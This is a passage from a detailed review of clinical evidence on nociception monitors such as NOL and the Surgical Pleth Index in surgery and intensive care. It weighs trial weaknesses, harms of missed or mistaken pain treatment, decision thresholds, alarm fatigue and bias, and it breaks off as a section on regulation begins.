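Both trials have weaknesses. Medasense, the manufacturer, partly funded SOLAR, and one SOLAR author had received a speaker's fee from the company. Abdomi-NOL had an author from Medasense. It also excluded 20 of 95 patients after randomisation. Half of them had chronic pain or were taking psychoactive drugs, which should have ruled them out from the start. Another was excluded because they reached the recovery room with a breathing tube still in place and could not rate their pain. Exclusions after randomisation can make the groups less comparable, although Fuica and colleagues say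 these were spread similarly across the groups.

NOL guidance may make low blood pressure more common. In Abdomi-NOL, mean arterial pressure fell below 55 mm Hg about three times as often in the guided group as in the control group (0.33 against 0.10 times an hour). The difference was borderline significant (P = 0.07), and the researchers consider it clinically unimportant because both groups equally often needed drugs to raise blood pressure. But NOL does not use blood pressure, so an anaesthetist who followed it closely could give fentanyl to a patient whose pressure was already low. A larger trial should test whether guidance increases the risk of low blood pressure.

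The third trial is the hardest to reconcile with the others. The researchers planned to enrol up to 144 patients having major abdominal surgery, but stopped after 72 because NOL guidance was unlikely to prove better. The trial's confidence interval includes a benefit of 1.4 points, so the result does not contradict Abdomi-NOL outright.

Guided patients in this trial needed about half as much morphine in the recovery room, a reduction of about 4 mg, but they had already received 200 micrograms more fentanyl, roughly equivalent to 20 mg of morphine. The reduction therefore doesn't show a benefit that the pain scores missed. The scores could miss one, because nurses give morphine until pain is tolerable, which tends to level out the scores.

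Patients whose pain relief was guided by NOL spent a median of 14 fewer minutes with the index above 25, but they woke with as much pain as the others. Judging the trial by NOL readings would have made the guidance look clearly successful. It is easy to make the same mistake in patients who never wake to rate their pain, because the index may be the only measure available.

### Why the same dose might hurt less

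In SOLAR and Abdomi-NOL, NOL guidance reduced pain without increasing the average dose of fentanyl. The FDA reports higher doses for Abdomi-NOL (351 and 338 micrograms) than the published paper does, but the difference between the groups is small in both. The researchers attribute the benefit to better timing and to doses that suited each patient. SOLAR gives this some support, because the dose per kilogram varied much more among guided patients than among controls, and the average heart rate when anaesthetists gave fentanyl was 69 in the guided group and 79 in the control group. Anaesthetists using the monitor seem to have treated nociception before it raised the heart rate.

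Stress hormones also rose less in SOLAR's guided patients, relative to levels before surgery. But those patients started with about 30% more cortisol, which by itself makes a relative rise look smaller. The FDA treats the hormone results as exploratory.

Abdomi-NOL offers less support for the timing explanation. If better-timed doses had suppressed nociception, guided patients should have had fewer episodes of NOL above 25. They had 1.57 an hour, compared with 1.96 in the control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and average NOL was the same in both groups. The guided group received its last dose of fentanyl 93 minutes before the end of surgery, and the control group 119 minutes before. That difference was not significant either, but a later dose would leave slightly more fentanyl in the body when patients woke.

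The control rule in SOLAR may also have been poor. A patient whose systolic pressure is normally 110 can respond strongly to an incision and stay under 140. Meijer and colleagues defend the fixed threshold because their patients had similar blood pressures before surgery, but accept that other thresholds might have given a different result. If the rule prompted treatment too late, SOLAR shows that NOL guidance is better than late treatment, which is easier to achieve than outperforming a careful anaesthetist.

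Results also depend on the opioid and the operation. Fuica and colleagues cite a trial in gynaecological surgery in which NOL guidance cut hourly fentanyl use by 25% but left pain unchanged. Average pain scores were below 3 in both groups, so there was little room for improvement. Remifentanil wears off within minutes of stopping the infusion, which makes pain after surgery a poor test of NOL guidance when this drug is used. This limits what we can learn about later pain from trials such as *Nociception level index-guided antinociception versus routine care during remifentanil-propofol anaesthesia* (Coeckelenbergh, Sessler and colleagues, 2023), which studied people having moderate-to-high-risk heart and blood-vessel surgery.

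### Pupils, pulse waves and children

In *Pupillary Pain Index-Guided Postoperative Pain Therapy in ENT Surgery* (2026), anaesthetists tested each patient's pupils once, at the end of an ear, nose or throat operation, and used the score to decide how much opioid to give before the patient woke. Patients in the guided group needed an average of 4.9 mg of opioid over the next two hours, compared with 6.5 mg in the control group. The 1.6 mg difference is small compared with the standard deviation between patients, which was 4.3 mg.

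SPI guidance has mostly made little difference. *Opioid administration guided by Surgical Pleth Index* (2025) tested it in orthopaedic patients who also had regional anaesthesia, which numbs the part of the body being operated on. Opioid doses, pain and recovery times were similar with and without SPI guidance. This was a hard setting for any monitor, because successful regional anaesthesia leaves little nociception to detect.

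Many trials take the amount of opioid used as their main outcome. *The use of the surgical pleth index to guide anaesthesia* (Bergman, Kalliomäki and colleagues, 2025) measured remifentanil use as its main outcome in 80 patients aged 50 and over. Using less opioid is a benefit only if patients are no worse off, and in one trial of the surgical pleth index they were worse off.

In *Comparison of Surgical Pleth Index guided analgesia with conventional analgesia practices in children*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2015) randomised 45 children having their tonsils and adenoids removed. Anaesthetists gave fentanyl when the Surgical Pleth Index stayed above 50 in 21 of the children, and followed conventional practice in the other 24. During surgery, blood pressure was at least 20% above its starting level in 36% of readings in the guided group and 25% in the control group. According to the trial's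 registry entry, MedPath's *The surgical pleth index-guided analgesia enhances postoperative pain and emergence agitation*, children in the guided group also had more pain and agitation afterwards and needed more painkillers.

Edry (2015), an anaesthetist and paid consultant to Medasense, argued that the fault lay with the protocol, not the index, because the children in both groups had received too little pain relief. Park and colleagues responded (*In Reply*) that they had deliberately given no opioid in advance because the operation is short, and an early dose could have exceeded what the children needed and hidden any effect of SPI.

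Neither group received an early dose, so its absence cannot by itself explain why the guided children did worse. But without that dose, nothing compensated if the threshold was too high for children. In *Nociception monitoring tools using autonomic tone changes for intraoperative analgesic guidance*, Lim now suggests keeping SPI at 40 or below in anaesthetised children. A child with an SPI of 45 would have received no fentanyl in the 2015 trial but would be above Lim's target. An index can therefore do harm by triggering treatment too rarely, which became apparent in this trial because the children woke up.

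*Effectiveness of newborn infant parasympathetic evaluation (NIPE) index* (2024) compared fentanyl guided by NIPE, an index for infants, with fentanyl guided by heart rate or blood pressure in children under 2. Doses and pain scores were similar in the two groups. NIPE closely tracked heart rate and blood pressure, so both groups probably received fentanyl at about the same times. Children this young cannot report their own pain, so the trial lacked the main advantage of testing a monitor in surgery. The researchers had to rely on FLACC, a behavioural scale that covers the face, legs, activity, crying and how easily the child can be consoled.

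### Pooled results

*Comparison of different monitors for measurement of nociception during general anaesthesia* (2025) is a network meta-analysis of 38 trials with 3,412 adults. This method also allows indirect comparisons. For example, if some trials compare NOL with usual care and others compare SPI with usual care, together they give an estimate of NOL against SPI.

Only pupil measurement reduced opioid use during surgery, by 2.4 standard deviations. An effect that large is hard to believe, and with a credible interval of 0.5 to 4.4, the true effect may be much smaller. Patients monitored this way also took longer to be ready to leave the recovery room. With NOL, anaesthetists could remove the breathing tube sooner. The review found no relevant differences in pain or nausea and concludes that the monitors have limited clinical benefit.

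Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of surgical pleth index-guided analgesia versus conventional analgesia technique*, found no difference in opioid use or pain across 14 trials of the surgical pleth index (SPI) in adults. Episodes of fast heart rate were half as common with SPI, and patients opened their eyes about two minutes sooner. SPI is calculated partly from heart rate and would be expected to prompt treatment for a fast pulse, so the drop in these episodes is little evidence of greater comfort.

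An earlier meta-analysis of 13 trials, *Does surgical plethysmographic index-guided analgesia affect opioid requirement and extubation time?* (2022), suggests one reason for the mixed results. SPI guidance reduced opioid use slightly, by 0.3 standard deviations, when anaesthetists also monitored the depth of anaesthesia, but increased it by 1.0 standard deviation when they did not. SPI can rise because a patient is too lightly anaesthetised, and an anaesthetist who isn't monitoring depth may give an opioid when the patient needs more anaesthetic. Nurses in intensive care could make the same mistake with a patient who is waking up frightened.

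The most recent review, *Decision Support Tools for Adjusting Perioperative Opioid Dosing* (Sunde, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2026), covers studies up to August 2025 but excludes studies of drugs used only during surgery, such as remifentanil. It included 11 studies of nociception monitors. In the randomised trials among them, monitor guidance had no significant effect on pain, opioid use or opioid side effects in the 24 hours after surgery. Sunde and colleagues also examined models that predict how much opioid a patient will need after an operation. These explained only 10% to 31% of the variation between patients, and none advised on the best dose.

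The null average does not rule out a benefit from NOL, because it combines results from several monitors, and a reduction in pain during the first 90 minutes could disappear from a 24-hour result. Bornemann-Cimenti, Lang-Illievich and Klivinyi (2024), who had published a meta-analysis of NOL trials, think NOL may reduce pain but wrote that the evidence is not robust enough to recommend general use. They were responding to a trial sequential analysis, which found that the trials so far included too few patients for a firm conclusion. A surgical department that bought the monitor might spare its patients some pain in the recovery room, but the evidence is too weak to rely on that benefit.

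### Trials in intensive care

Çalışkan and colleagues (2024), in *Pain monitoring in intensive care*, randomised 60 adults admitted to intensive care after general anaesthesia, 30 to each group. Staff dosed painkillers by NOL in one group and by a numeric rating scale and CPOT in the other. The numeric scale implies that at least some control patients could report their pain. The control treatment was therefore much better than the pulse and blood pressure rules used in SOLAR, but the trial was not confined to patients who cannot self-report.

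Patients in the NOL group received significantly less painkiller (P = 0.036), and pain scores did not differ significantly between the groups. If both results hold, using NOL spared patients some unnecessary drugs. But 30 patients per group is too few to show that pain was equal. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial this size could easily miss a 1-point difference.

The lower doses may also have a less favourable explanation. NOL may miss a steady ache, so staff who waited for it to pass a threshold could give lower doses whether or not the patient was comfortable. Pain ratings from patients who could speak are the best check for this error. For patients who could not speak, the only check is CPOT, and sedation lowers CPOT scores.

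ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Nociception Monitoring in Intensive Care* describes a completed trial at Haseki Training and Research Hospital in Turkey. The 40 palliative patients were all unconscious, had breathing tubes or tracheostomies, and needed daily care for pressure ulcers. All received tramadol before the procedure. During it, nurses gave patients in one group fentanyl if NOL stayed above 25 for over a minute, and patients in the other group fentanyl if CPOT scores remained high.

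The main outcome was the total amount of painkiller given. If nurses gave half as much fentanyl in the NOL group, it could mean that CPOT had led them to treat harmless reflexes or that NOL had led them to leave pain untreated, and we could not tell which from the amount alone. The trial also excluded patients on vasopressors, those with poor circulation to the skin, and those on continuous sedation or painkillers, so even a clear result would apply to few ventilated patients.

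The patients in a planned Spanish trial most closely resemble those for whom developers want these monitors. CTIS's *Evaluation of Opioid Consumption Using Objective Nociceptive Monitoring*, an entry based on the European trial register, describes a study of 144 patients at a hospital in Girona who need deep sedation and neuromuscular blockade. The trial received authorisation in July 2025, and a year later the entry still listed recruitment as pending. The team will compare opioid use over 72 hours with and without NOL, in patients sedated with inhaled isoflurane and in patients sedated intravenously. It will also record opioid withdrawal, time to awakening, delirium (acute confusion), length of stay and deaths.

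Those outcomes are well chosen, but the trial may be too small for some of them. The planned comparisons imply four groups, with 36 patients each if they are equal in size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in delirium from 50% to 30%, a trial needs about 90 patients per group. Combining the two NOL groups into one and the two control groups into another would give 72 patients in each, which is still too few.

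### From two hours of surgery to days of sedation

Operations in SOLAR lasted about two hours on average, but patients sedated for several days can become tolerant to an opioid, accumulate it if their liver or kidneys are failing, and go into withdrawal when staff reduce the dose. A rule of giving more fentanyl when NOL is above 25 does not account for these effects. Withdrawal could raise NOL, and staff following the rule would then give more of the drug they were trying to stop.

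The surgical trials also enrolled healthier people than those in intensive care. SOLAR excluded anyone with a disorder of the brain or nerves, or a heart rate above 90 before surgery. Many intensive care patients would meet at least one of these exclusion criteria on arrival.

The control treatment also differs between surgery and intensive care. During surgery, an anaesthetist without a nociception monitor has little besides pulse and blood pressure to guide pain relief. In intensive care, nurses can often use CPOT or ask the patient, so a monitor that outperforms vital signs during surgery may add nothing there. Paralysed patients are the exception because, like surgical patients, they show no behaviour to score. For them, the comparison made in surgical trials is reasonably close to the choice clinicians face, which makes the Girona trial a sensible next step despite its size.

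A patient's later report is also less useful after a week of sedation than after an operation. Surgical patients can rate their pain as it happens in the 90 minutes after they wake, but patients who wake from long sedation would have to remember pain from days earlier, despite amnesia or delirium. Harm from poor dosing could instead appear as delirium, more days on the ventilator, or pain that lasts for months. Each of these has many other causes, so a trial would need far more patients to detect the monitor's effect on them than on pain scores.

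In SOLAR, anaesthetists could also overrule the index, and some of its success may have come from their judgement about when to do so. An automatic opioid infusion system would lack that safeguard unless a clinician supervised it, so the trial is poor evidence for unsupervised dosing by NOL.

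## Evidence of harm when pain is missed or wrongly inferred

Trials of pain monitors have been too small to measure effects on delirium, time on a ventilator or lasting pain. Most evidence of these harms comes from studies of patients treated without pain software, in which researchers recorded who had pain or received an opioid and what happened to them afterwards. The sickest patients tend to have more pain, receive more drugs and have worse outcomes, so a link between any two of these does not show that one caused the other.

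### Pain that outlasts intensive care

In *Prevalence and risk factors of significant persistent pain symptoms*, Bourdiol, Legros and colleagues (2023) followed 814 patients from 26 French intensive care units. Three months after admission, 48% rated their pain at 3 or more out of 10. Pain at three months affected 57% of those who had left intensive care in pain and a third of the others. After adjustment for other risk factors, leaving in pain was associated with 2.4 times the odds of pain at three months.

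Untreated pain may sensitise the nervous system and so become chronic, which would explain this result. But an injury such as a broken pelvis can hurt on both dates however well staff treat the pain in between, and the odds of lasting pain were 3.5 times as high in patients admitted with injuries as in those admitted with sepsis. The study also provides little evidence about people who cannot self-report, because the median time on a ventilator was zero days and doctors enrolled only patients whose pain they could assess at discharge.

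*Incidence and Associated Factors for Chronic Pain After ICU Discharge* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 328 survivors, most of whom had been on a ventilator. Three months after leaving a unit in Zhejiang, China, a third had new pain, though it was usually mild. The odds of new pain were 27% higher for each extra day of ventilation and 34% higher for each day of severe inflammation. The researchers did not include pain during the stay as a possible risk factor, so the results cannot show whether missed pain contributed.

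The shoulder was the most common site, affecting 42% of those with new pain. Yin and colleagues suggest muscle weakness, catheters and poor repositioning as causes. If a pain monitor sounded an alarm each time nurses moved the arm, someone might examine the shoulder, but the monitor would not prevent the injury.

### Awake and unable to move

Many survivors also have symptoms of post-traumatic stress. *Study on post-traumatic stress disorder and influencing factors in adult ICU patients* found the disorder in 14.9% of ventilated patients. *Risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptoms following critical illness* reports high levels of symptoms in nearly 20%, more often among those who were given large doses of the sedative lorazepam. Lorazepam may have contributed, or staff may have given more of it to patients who were already distressed. Neither figure shows how much of the post-traumatic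 stress came from pain.

The evidence is more direct for patients who wake while paralysed. In *The ED-AWARENESS Study*, Pappal, Roberts and colleagues (2021) questioned 383 people who had been on a ventilator in a St. Louis emergency department. Twenty-seven remembered being awake and unable to move. Three experts compared each account with the drug records and judged that 10 of the 27 (2.6% of everyone questioned) had definitely or possibly been aware during paralysis. These 10 scored an average of 13.4 out of 21 for how threatened they had felt, compared with 8.5 for the other patients.

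Seven of the 10 patients had received rocuronium, a paralysing drug that can outlast the sedative given with it, compared with 31% of the others. Ten cases at one hospital are too few to show that rocuronium was the cause, and some of the memories may have been false. Still, the rate of awareness is far above the 0.1% to 0.2% that researchers find after surgery. *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder* (2023), the protocol for a larger trial of prevention, estimates a rate of 3.3% to 7.4% among emergency survivors who received a paralysing drug. The trial was still recruiting in May 2026, according to its registry entry, *The ED-AWARENESS-2 Trial*.

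*Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) reviews a British national audit of people who woke during surgery. Only those who had received paralysing drugs suffered psychological trauma, and they found the paralysis more distressing than any pain. They recognised pain, but being unable to move was new to them, and some felt entombed. If a monitor indicated pain in such a patient and the nurse gave only an opioid, the drug might relieve the pain but leave the patient awake and terrified.

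Most American units give paralysed patients both a sedative and a painkiller. *Guideline-Concordant Sedative and Analgesia Use in Critically Ill Patients* examined billing records for 363,382 patient-days of paralysis at 871 hospitals. The hospitals billed for both drugs on 95.1% of those days, for a sedative but no painkiller on 4.3%, and for neither on 0.2%. Billing records cannot show whether the doses were large enough.

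Clinicians rely on vital signs to judge how much sedation a paralysed patient needs. *Neuromuscular blockade management in the critically Ill patient* recommends treating a fast pulse, high blood pressure and sweating as signs of inadequate sedation. A pain program would classify the same signs as pain. When it is safe, staff can find out which is the cause by pausing the paralysing drug and watching how the patient behaves.

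### Delirium from pain or from opioids

Pain could plausibly cause delirium, since it raises stress hormones and disturbs sleep. In *Understanding the association between pain and delirium in older hospital inpatients*, White, Bazo-Alvarez and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of older people on ordinary wards. They excluded intensive care because pain is hard to measure objectively in sedated patients. *The association between pain, analgesia, and delirium among critically ill adults* (2025) reviews 90 intensive care studies, but many had a critical risk of bias.

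Two cohort studies, apparently from the same Dutch unit, each included more than 4,000 adults. *Relationship Between Pain and Delirium in Critically Ill Adults* (Wu, Vernooij and colleagues) tested whether pain predicted delirium the following day, and *Opioid use increases the risk of delirium in critically ill adults* (Duprey, Dijkstra-Kersten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether opioids did. *Association between opioid infusion use and duration of mechanical ventilation* (Ong, Devlin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed randomised trials that compared sedation with and without a continuous opioid infusion. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means higher odds of delirium.

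| Source | Comparison | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White and colleagues, older inpatients | Severe pain at rest | 3.42 (2.09 to 5.59) |
| 2025 review, intensive care | Pain, for new delirium | 3.70 (1.73 to 7.93) |
| The same | Fentanyl | 2.49 (1.45 to 4.27) |
| Wu and colleagues, intensive care | Any pain, for delirium next day | 0.96 (0.76 to 1.21) |
| Duprey and colleagues, intensive care | Any opioid, for delirium next day | 1.45 (1.24 to 1.69) |
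| Ong and colleagues, three randomised trials | Opioid infusion | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.47) |

If 20% of patients would become delirious without an opioid, an odds ratio of 1.45 would mean that about 27% become delirious with one. The Dutch researchers counted only delirium that came after the opioid, so it cannot have been the reason for the dose. But staff may have given opioids to patients who were already getting worse in ways the records did not capture. In the same study, severe pain was associated with lower odds of delirium (odds ratio 0.72), perhaps because a patient who can report severe pain is thinking clearly.

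Studies also disagree on whether delirium is more common at higher opioid doses. *Validation of PREdiction of DELIRium in ICu patients (PRE-DELIRIC) model* found delirium in 16% of patients in the lowest tenth of opioid doses and 64% in the highest, a raw comparison that does not account for how ill they were. In general hospital patients, *Comparative risk of delirium among opioid users for non-cancer pain* found no strong link between daily dose and delirium. Very low doses may also carry a risk. Among the 541 people with hip fractures in *Delirium‐associated medication in people at risk*, those who received less than the equivalent of 10 mg of morphine a day had 5.4 times the odds of delirium. Untreated pain could explain this, but so could doctors giving less opioid to frail, confused patients.

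Unlike the Dutch opioid study, the randomised trials assigned the drug by chance, and their results point in the opposite direction. But their evidence is weak. Ong and colleagues rate its certainty as very low, most of the trials were not blinded, and the two designed to study delirium came from one centre over a similar period, so they may share patients. The control groups in those two trials received midazolam without an opioid infusion and may have needed more midazolam, which can itself cause delirium. This evidence would not support a developer's claim that a pain monitor prevents delirium, whether by detecting more pain or by reducing opioid use.

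### Slowed breathing, longer ventilation and withdrawal

The best evidence that a painkiller can harm without helping comes from the POPPI trial at a hospital in Oxford, reported in *Analgesic efficacy and safety of morphine* (Hartley, Moultrie and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled premature babies who were breathing without a ventilator and needed a heel prick and an eye examination on the same morning. An hour before these procedures, 15 babies received oral morphine at 100 micrograms per kilogram and 15 received a placebo.

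| | Morphine (15 babies) | Placebo (15 babies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breathing pauses that required resuscitation with a mask | 3 | 0 |
| Needed more breathing support within 24 hours | 5 | 0 |
| New or more frequent breathing pauses within 24 hours | 8 | 3 |
| Average PIPP-R pain score after the eye examination (0 to 21) | 11.1 | 10.5 |

The team had planned to enrol 156 babies but stopped after 31 because the resuscitations crossed a safety limit set in advance. One of the 31 left before monitoring began. With so few babies, the true rate of resuscitation at this dose could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. The trial was also too small to rule out that morphine lowered the pain score by as much as 2 points, the smallest change the researchers considered worthwhile. But brain responses to the heel prick showed no sign of relief either.

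The babies in this trial were having painful procedures, so nobody had wrongly inferred their pain. But the trial shows what one dose can do to a baby breathing unaided, and a false alarm would expose a baby who isn't in pain to the same risk. Hartley and colleagues warn against applying the result to ventilated infants, in whom staff can manage slowed breathing.

Morphine also lowered the babies' average heart rate by up to 14 beats a minute and their breathing rate by 8 breaths a minute, for six hours or more. A program could easily have misclassified these side effects as signs of comfort.

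No baby in either group needed drugs for low blood pressure. Adults in intensive care are at greater risk because many already depend on vasopressors, and both opioids and the sedative propofol can lower blood pressure further. The Abdomi-NOL trial found more low blood pressure with monitor-guided fentanyl, though chance could explain the difference.

A ventilator protects an adult from the immediate danger of slowed breathing, but opioids may delay its removal. In three trials pooled by Ong and colleagues, patients on opioid infusions spent 3.6 hours longer on the ventilator (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 5.0). Many of them had just had heart surgery and needed only brief ventilation, so the delay could be quite different after a week of sedation. The review also found fewer deaths with opioid infusions. Both results have very low certainty, so an assessment of harm that includes the delay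 should also include the lower mortality.

Withdrawal is easier to attribute to the drug because it begins when staff reduce the dose. Moisa, Tuculeanu and colleagues (2025), in *Iatrogenic withdrawal syndrome in adult intensive care unit*, found withdrawal rates from 13.6% to 49.5% in studies of adults who had received opioids, often with sedatives. The range is wide partly because researchers define withdrawal differently. In one study, the risk was higher in patients who received fentanyl for more than 72 hours or at more than 1,200 micrograms a day.

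Zalba-Etayo, Serrano-Ferrer and Cabrerizo-García (2026), in *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Opioid Withdrawal Syndrome in Adults*, diagnosed withdrawal in 22 of 66 long-stay survivors in Zaragoza; 20 of the cases were mild. They made the diagnoses from old notes, using a scale that gives points for a fast pulse, sweating, restlessness and wide pupils, so some of these patients may have been in pain or delirious instead. None of the 39 British units surveyed in *Opioid, sedative, preadmission medication and iatrogenic withdrawal risk* screened for withdrawal, although nearly half of the patients on opioids had received them for more than four days.

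### When bleeding or infection looks like pain

Suppose a man in intensive care is bleeding slowly inside his abdomen. Over two hours, his heart rate rises from 84 to 112 beats per minute, but his systolic pressure falls only from 124 to 116 mmHg because his baroreflex is compensating. The amplitude of his fingertip pulse also falls. A program that relies on heart rate and fingertip pulse reports probable pain, and the nurse gives him fentanyl.

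Twenty minutes later, he is still bleeding, and the fentanyl has weakened the sympathetic response that was supporting his blood pressure, which is now 98. Because his pulse is 100 and his pain score has fallen, the alarm appears to have been correct. If the nurse trusts the score, the next alarm will lead to another dose and further delay before anyone orders a scan or calls the surgeon.

Staff can also mistake the fast breathing of sepsis for pain. If they then give an opioid that slows the patient's breathing from 28 to 18 breaths a minute, they lose one of the signs they use to recognise sepsis, and the infection continues untreated.

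A correct alarm can also delay a diagnosis. If the join in the man's bowel begins to leak, it will hurt, and he should have pain relief, but he also needs an operation. A nurse who notices new pain in a previously comfortable patient will usually ask what has changed. A display that shows only a high pain score gives the nurse a reason to treat the pain but doesn't prompt them to look for its cause.

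Zalba-Etayo and colleagues note that staff may attribute a fast pulse, high blood pressure and sweating to withdrawal, delirium, pain, low oxygen or sepsis. Known physiology suggests that a pain monitor could lead staff to the wrong cause, but researchers do not seem to have counted how often this happens. Checking blood pressure, temperature, surgical drains and the latest blood tests before giving a second dose of pain relief would catch many of these cases.

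### How likely pain must be before treatment

Both errors do harm, so the decision to treat depends on how likely pain is and how bad each error would be. *The threshold model revisited* describes a rule for such decisions by Pauker and Kassirer. Let P be the probability of pain, H the harm of giving a dose to a patient who is not in pain, and B the net benefit of giving it to one who is, after subtracting side effects. On average, a dose gains P × B and costs (1 − P) × H. The gain is larger than the cost when

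P > H ÷ (H + B)

If B is four times H, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the same reasoning to biopsies. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The values in the next table are invented, but they show how much the threshold depends on the patient and the treatment.

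| Patient and treatment | H | B | Treat above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ventilated adult, small dose of fentanyl | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| The same adult with dangerously low blood pressure | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Newborn breathing unaided, oral morphine | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| The same newborn, swaddling and a little sugar solution | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5% |

The ventilator keeps the adult breathing if fentanyl suppresses his breathing, but the newborn has no such protection. The value of B for oral morphine in the newborn is also higher than the evidence supports, since POPPI found no sign of relief. If B were zero, the threshold would be 100%, and the dose would be wrong even for a baby who was certainly in pain. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that more effective treatments have lower thresholds. A monitor with one fixed alarm level for every patient and drug does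 not account for these differences.

Nobody has measured H and B on a common scale, and reasonable people will weigh them differently. A patient who dreads pain more than a longer stay might want treatment at 10%. Families and staff must guess this preference when a patient cannot express it, but a patient awaiting surgery could state it in advance.

*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* explains that the rule also assumes the model's predicted probability is correct. Staff therefore cannot rely on comparing a poorly calibrated score with the threshold, even if the score ranks patients well.

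The Tohoku pain index probably overstates the chance that a patient is in pain. After correction for the artificial painful cases in its training data, an index of 20 would correspond to a real probability of about 1%. A nurse who took the index literally and gave fentanyl at 20 would treat many patients who were very unlikely to be in pain.

A score can also be well calibrated for one group of patients but not for another. In the PRE-DELIRIC study, which predicted delirium rather than pain, half of the 1,775 patients who received sedatives developed delirium, and the score underestimated the risk for those with predicted risks between 12% and 60%. Its AUROC in these patients was only 0.60. A pain score calibrated on a whole unit could be similarly wrong for sedated patients, who are most likely to need it.

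Decision curve analysis uses the threshold to weigh false alarms against correct ones. With t as the threshold, the formula is

net benefit = (correct alarms ÷ all assessments) − (false alarms ÷ all assessments) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The 2023 Tohoku model would give about 24 correct alarms and 53 false ones in 1,000 assessments. At a treatment threshold of 20%, each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct one, so the net benefit equals treating about 11 patients in pain with no needless doses. At 50%, a false alarm counts as much as a correct one, and the net harm equals 29 needless doses. Giving fentanyl at every alarm would therefore be better than treating nobody at the 20% threshold, but worse at 50%.

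*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) shows that net benefit depends partly on how well a model is calibrated among the patients it selects for treatment. Developers can recalibrate a model against nurses' scores, but its output is then the probability that a nurse would record pain. If nurses miss half of the pain in deeply sedated patients and rarely record pain that isn't there, a displayed probability of 10% corresponds to about a 20% probability of pain, which is high enough to treat the ventilated adult in the table. Without self-report, nobody can determine how large this correction should be.

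### What a displayed score does to staff

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. The evidence comes from other clinical software. For example, doctors misread electrocardiograms more often when a program has first given them a wrong interpretation. The surgical trials of NOL could not test for this tendency because nobody knew which readings were wrong about pain.

Relying on a program to decide which patients to assess can make care worse, even if the program is fairly good at detecting pain. Suppose nurses assess every patient with a behavioural scale that detects 70% of painful cases. The unit then installs a program that flags 75% of painful cases, and busy nurses begin to assess only the flagged patients. If the two methods miss cases independently, staff now detect 70% of 75%, or about 53%. The program would have helped if nurses had kept assessing every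 patient and used the flags to prompt extra assessments.

Frequent false alarms can lead staff to miss real pain. Bedside monitors already sound many alarms that need no action, and staff who hear them all day respond more slowly or turn down the volume. At the rates reported from Tohoku, more than two-thirds of pain alarms would be false, so nurses might reasonably learn to ignore them. Pain alarms could also distract staff from a warning of low oxygen. Alarm fatigue is well documented for ordinary monitors and is likely with pain alarms too, but its severity would depend on how often they sound and how much work each one creates.

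A low score could also become a reason to deny pain relief. Emergency staff in Quebec already tended to doubt reports of severe pain from patients with normal vital signs. If a program turned those vital signs into a pain score of 12 out of 100, their doubt might seem scientific. The risk is greatest for patients who can communicate a little. If a ventilated woman nods when the nurse asks whether she is in pain, her answer is better evidence than the score, but staff can doubt a nod more easily than a clear number.

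Hospitals could limit this harm by having staff assess the patient when a score is high, but never skip an assessment or a planned dose before a painful procedure because a score is low. This rule would sacrifice much of the reduction in opioid use expected from monitors. That tradeoff seems reasonable, since a low NOL at rest may only mean that nothing painful is being done to the patient.

### Whose pain the errors affect most

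Training labels may be less accurate for some groups than for others. American studies have repeatedly found that Black patients receive less treatment for pain than white patients with similar complaints. If nurses also give Black patients lower pain scores, a model trained on those scores will tend to reproduce the difference, even without race as an input, because other entries in the record can correlate with race.

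A model can miss more pain in one group of patients than in another and still score perfectly when tested against nurses' records. Suppose two groups of 100 patients each include 40 in pain. Nurses record pain in 32 of those 40 in the first group and 20 in the second, and the model reproduces their records exactly. Its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC against the nurses' scores are perfect in both groups, but it misses 8 patients in pain in the first group and 20 in the second. Comparing the model with self-report separately for each group would reveal the difference, but only among patients who can answer.

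Using drug records as inputs can also introduce the same bias. The Duke University model relied heavily on them, and its patients had sickle cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black people. If hospital staff doubted these patients and withheld opioids, the missing doses would lower the model's estimate of their pain and seem to confirm the staff's doubts.

Disability can make pain scores too high or too low. Stiff muscles from cerebral palsy can raise a comfortable patient's CPOT score, while facial weakness after a stroke can lower the score of a patient in pain. Vital signs can also mislead, because a high spinal cord injury or diabetic nerve damage can alter how the heart and sweat glands respond to pain. Developers often exclude such patients to get cleaner data, which leaves their programs untested in people who may find it especially hard to communicate pain.

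The sensor may also be less accurate for some patients. Pulse oximeters estimate oxygen saturation from how much red and infrared light passes through the finger. In people with dark skin, they show a normal saturation when the true level is low more often than in people with light skin. This evidence comes from comparing oxygen readings with blood samples, so it does not establish that a pain index is less accurate in these patients.

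The error could still affect pain assessment indirectly. Low oxygen raises heart rate and breathing rate. If the oximeter misses the low oxygen, a program may attribute these changes to pain, and an opioid given in response can slow the patient's breathing and lower oxygen further. A ventilator set to deliver a fixed number of breaths would limit this fall, but a patient breathing unaided would not be protected in this way.

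Skin tone probably affects heart rate readings less than oxygen saturation readings, because heart rate depends only on the timing of each beat, and electrocardiogram electrodes do not use light. NOL and SPI also use the size of the finger pulse. SPI rescales it against the patient's earlier readings, which should cancel a constant effect of skin colour but would not remove extra noise from a weaker signal. Researchers could test for these effects by measuring skin tone and reporting how signal failures and agreement with self-report vary with it. Measured skin tone is more informative here than race, because people of the same race vary widely in how much light their skin absorbs.

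## What regulators and professional bodies require

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new kind of pain monitor until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence for it. On 17 February 2023, the agency authorised the PMD-200, the Medasense monitor that displays NOL.

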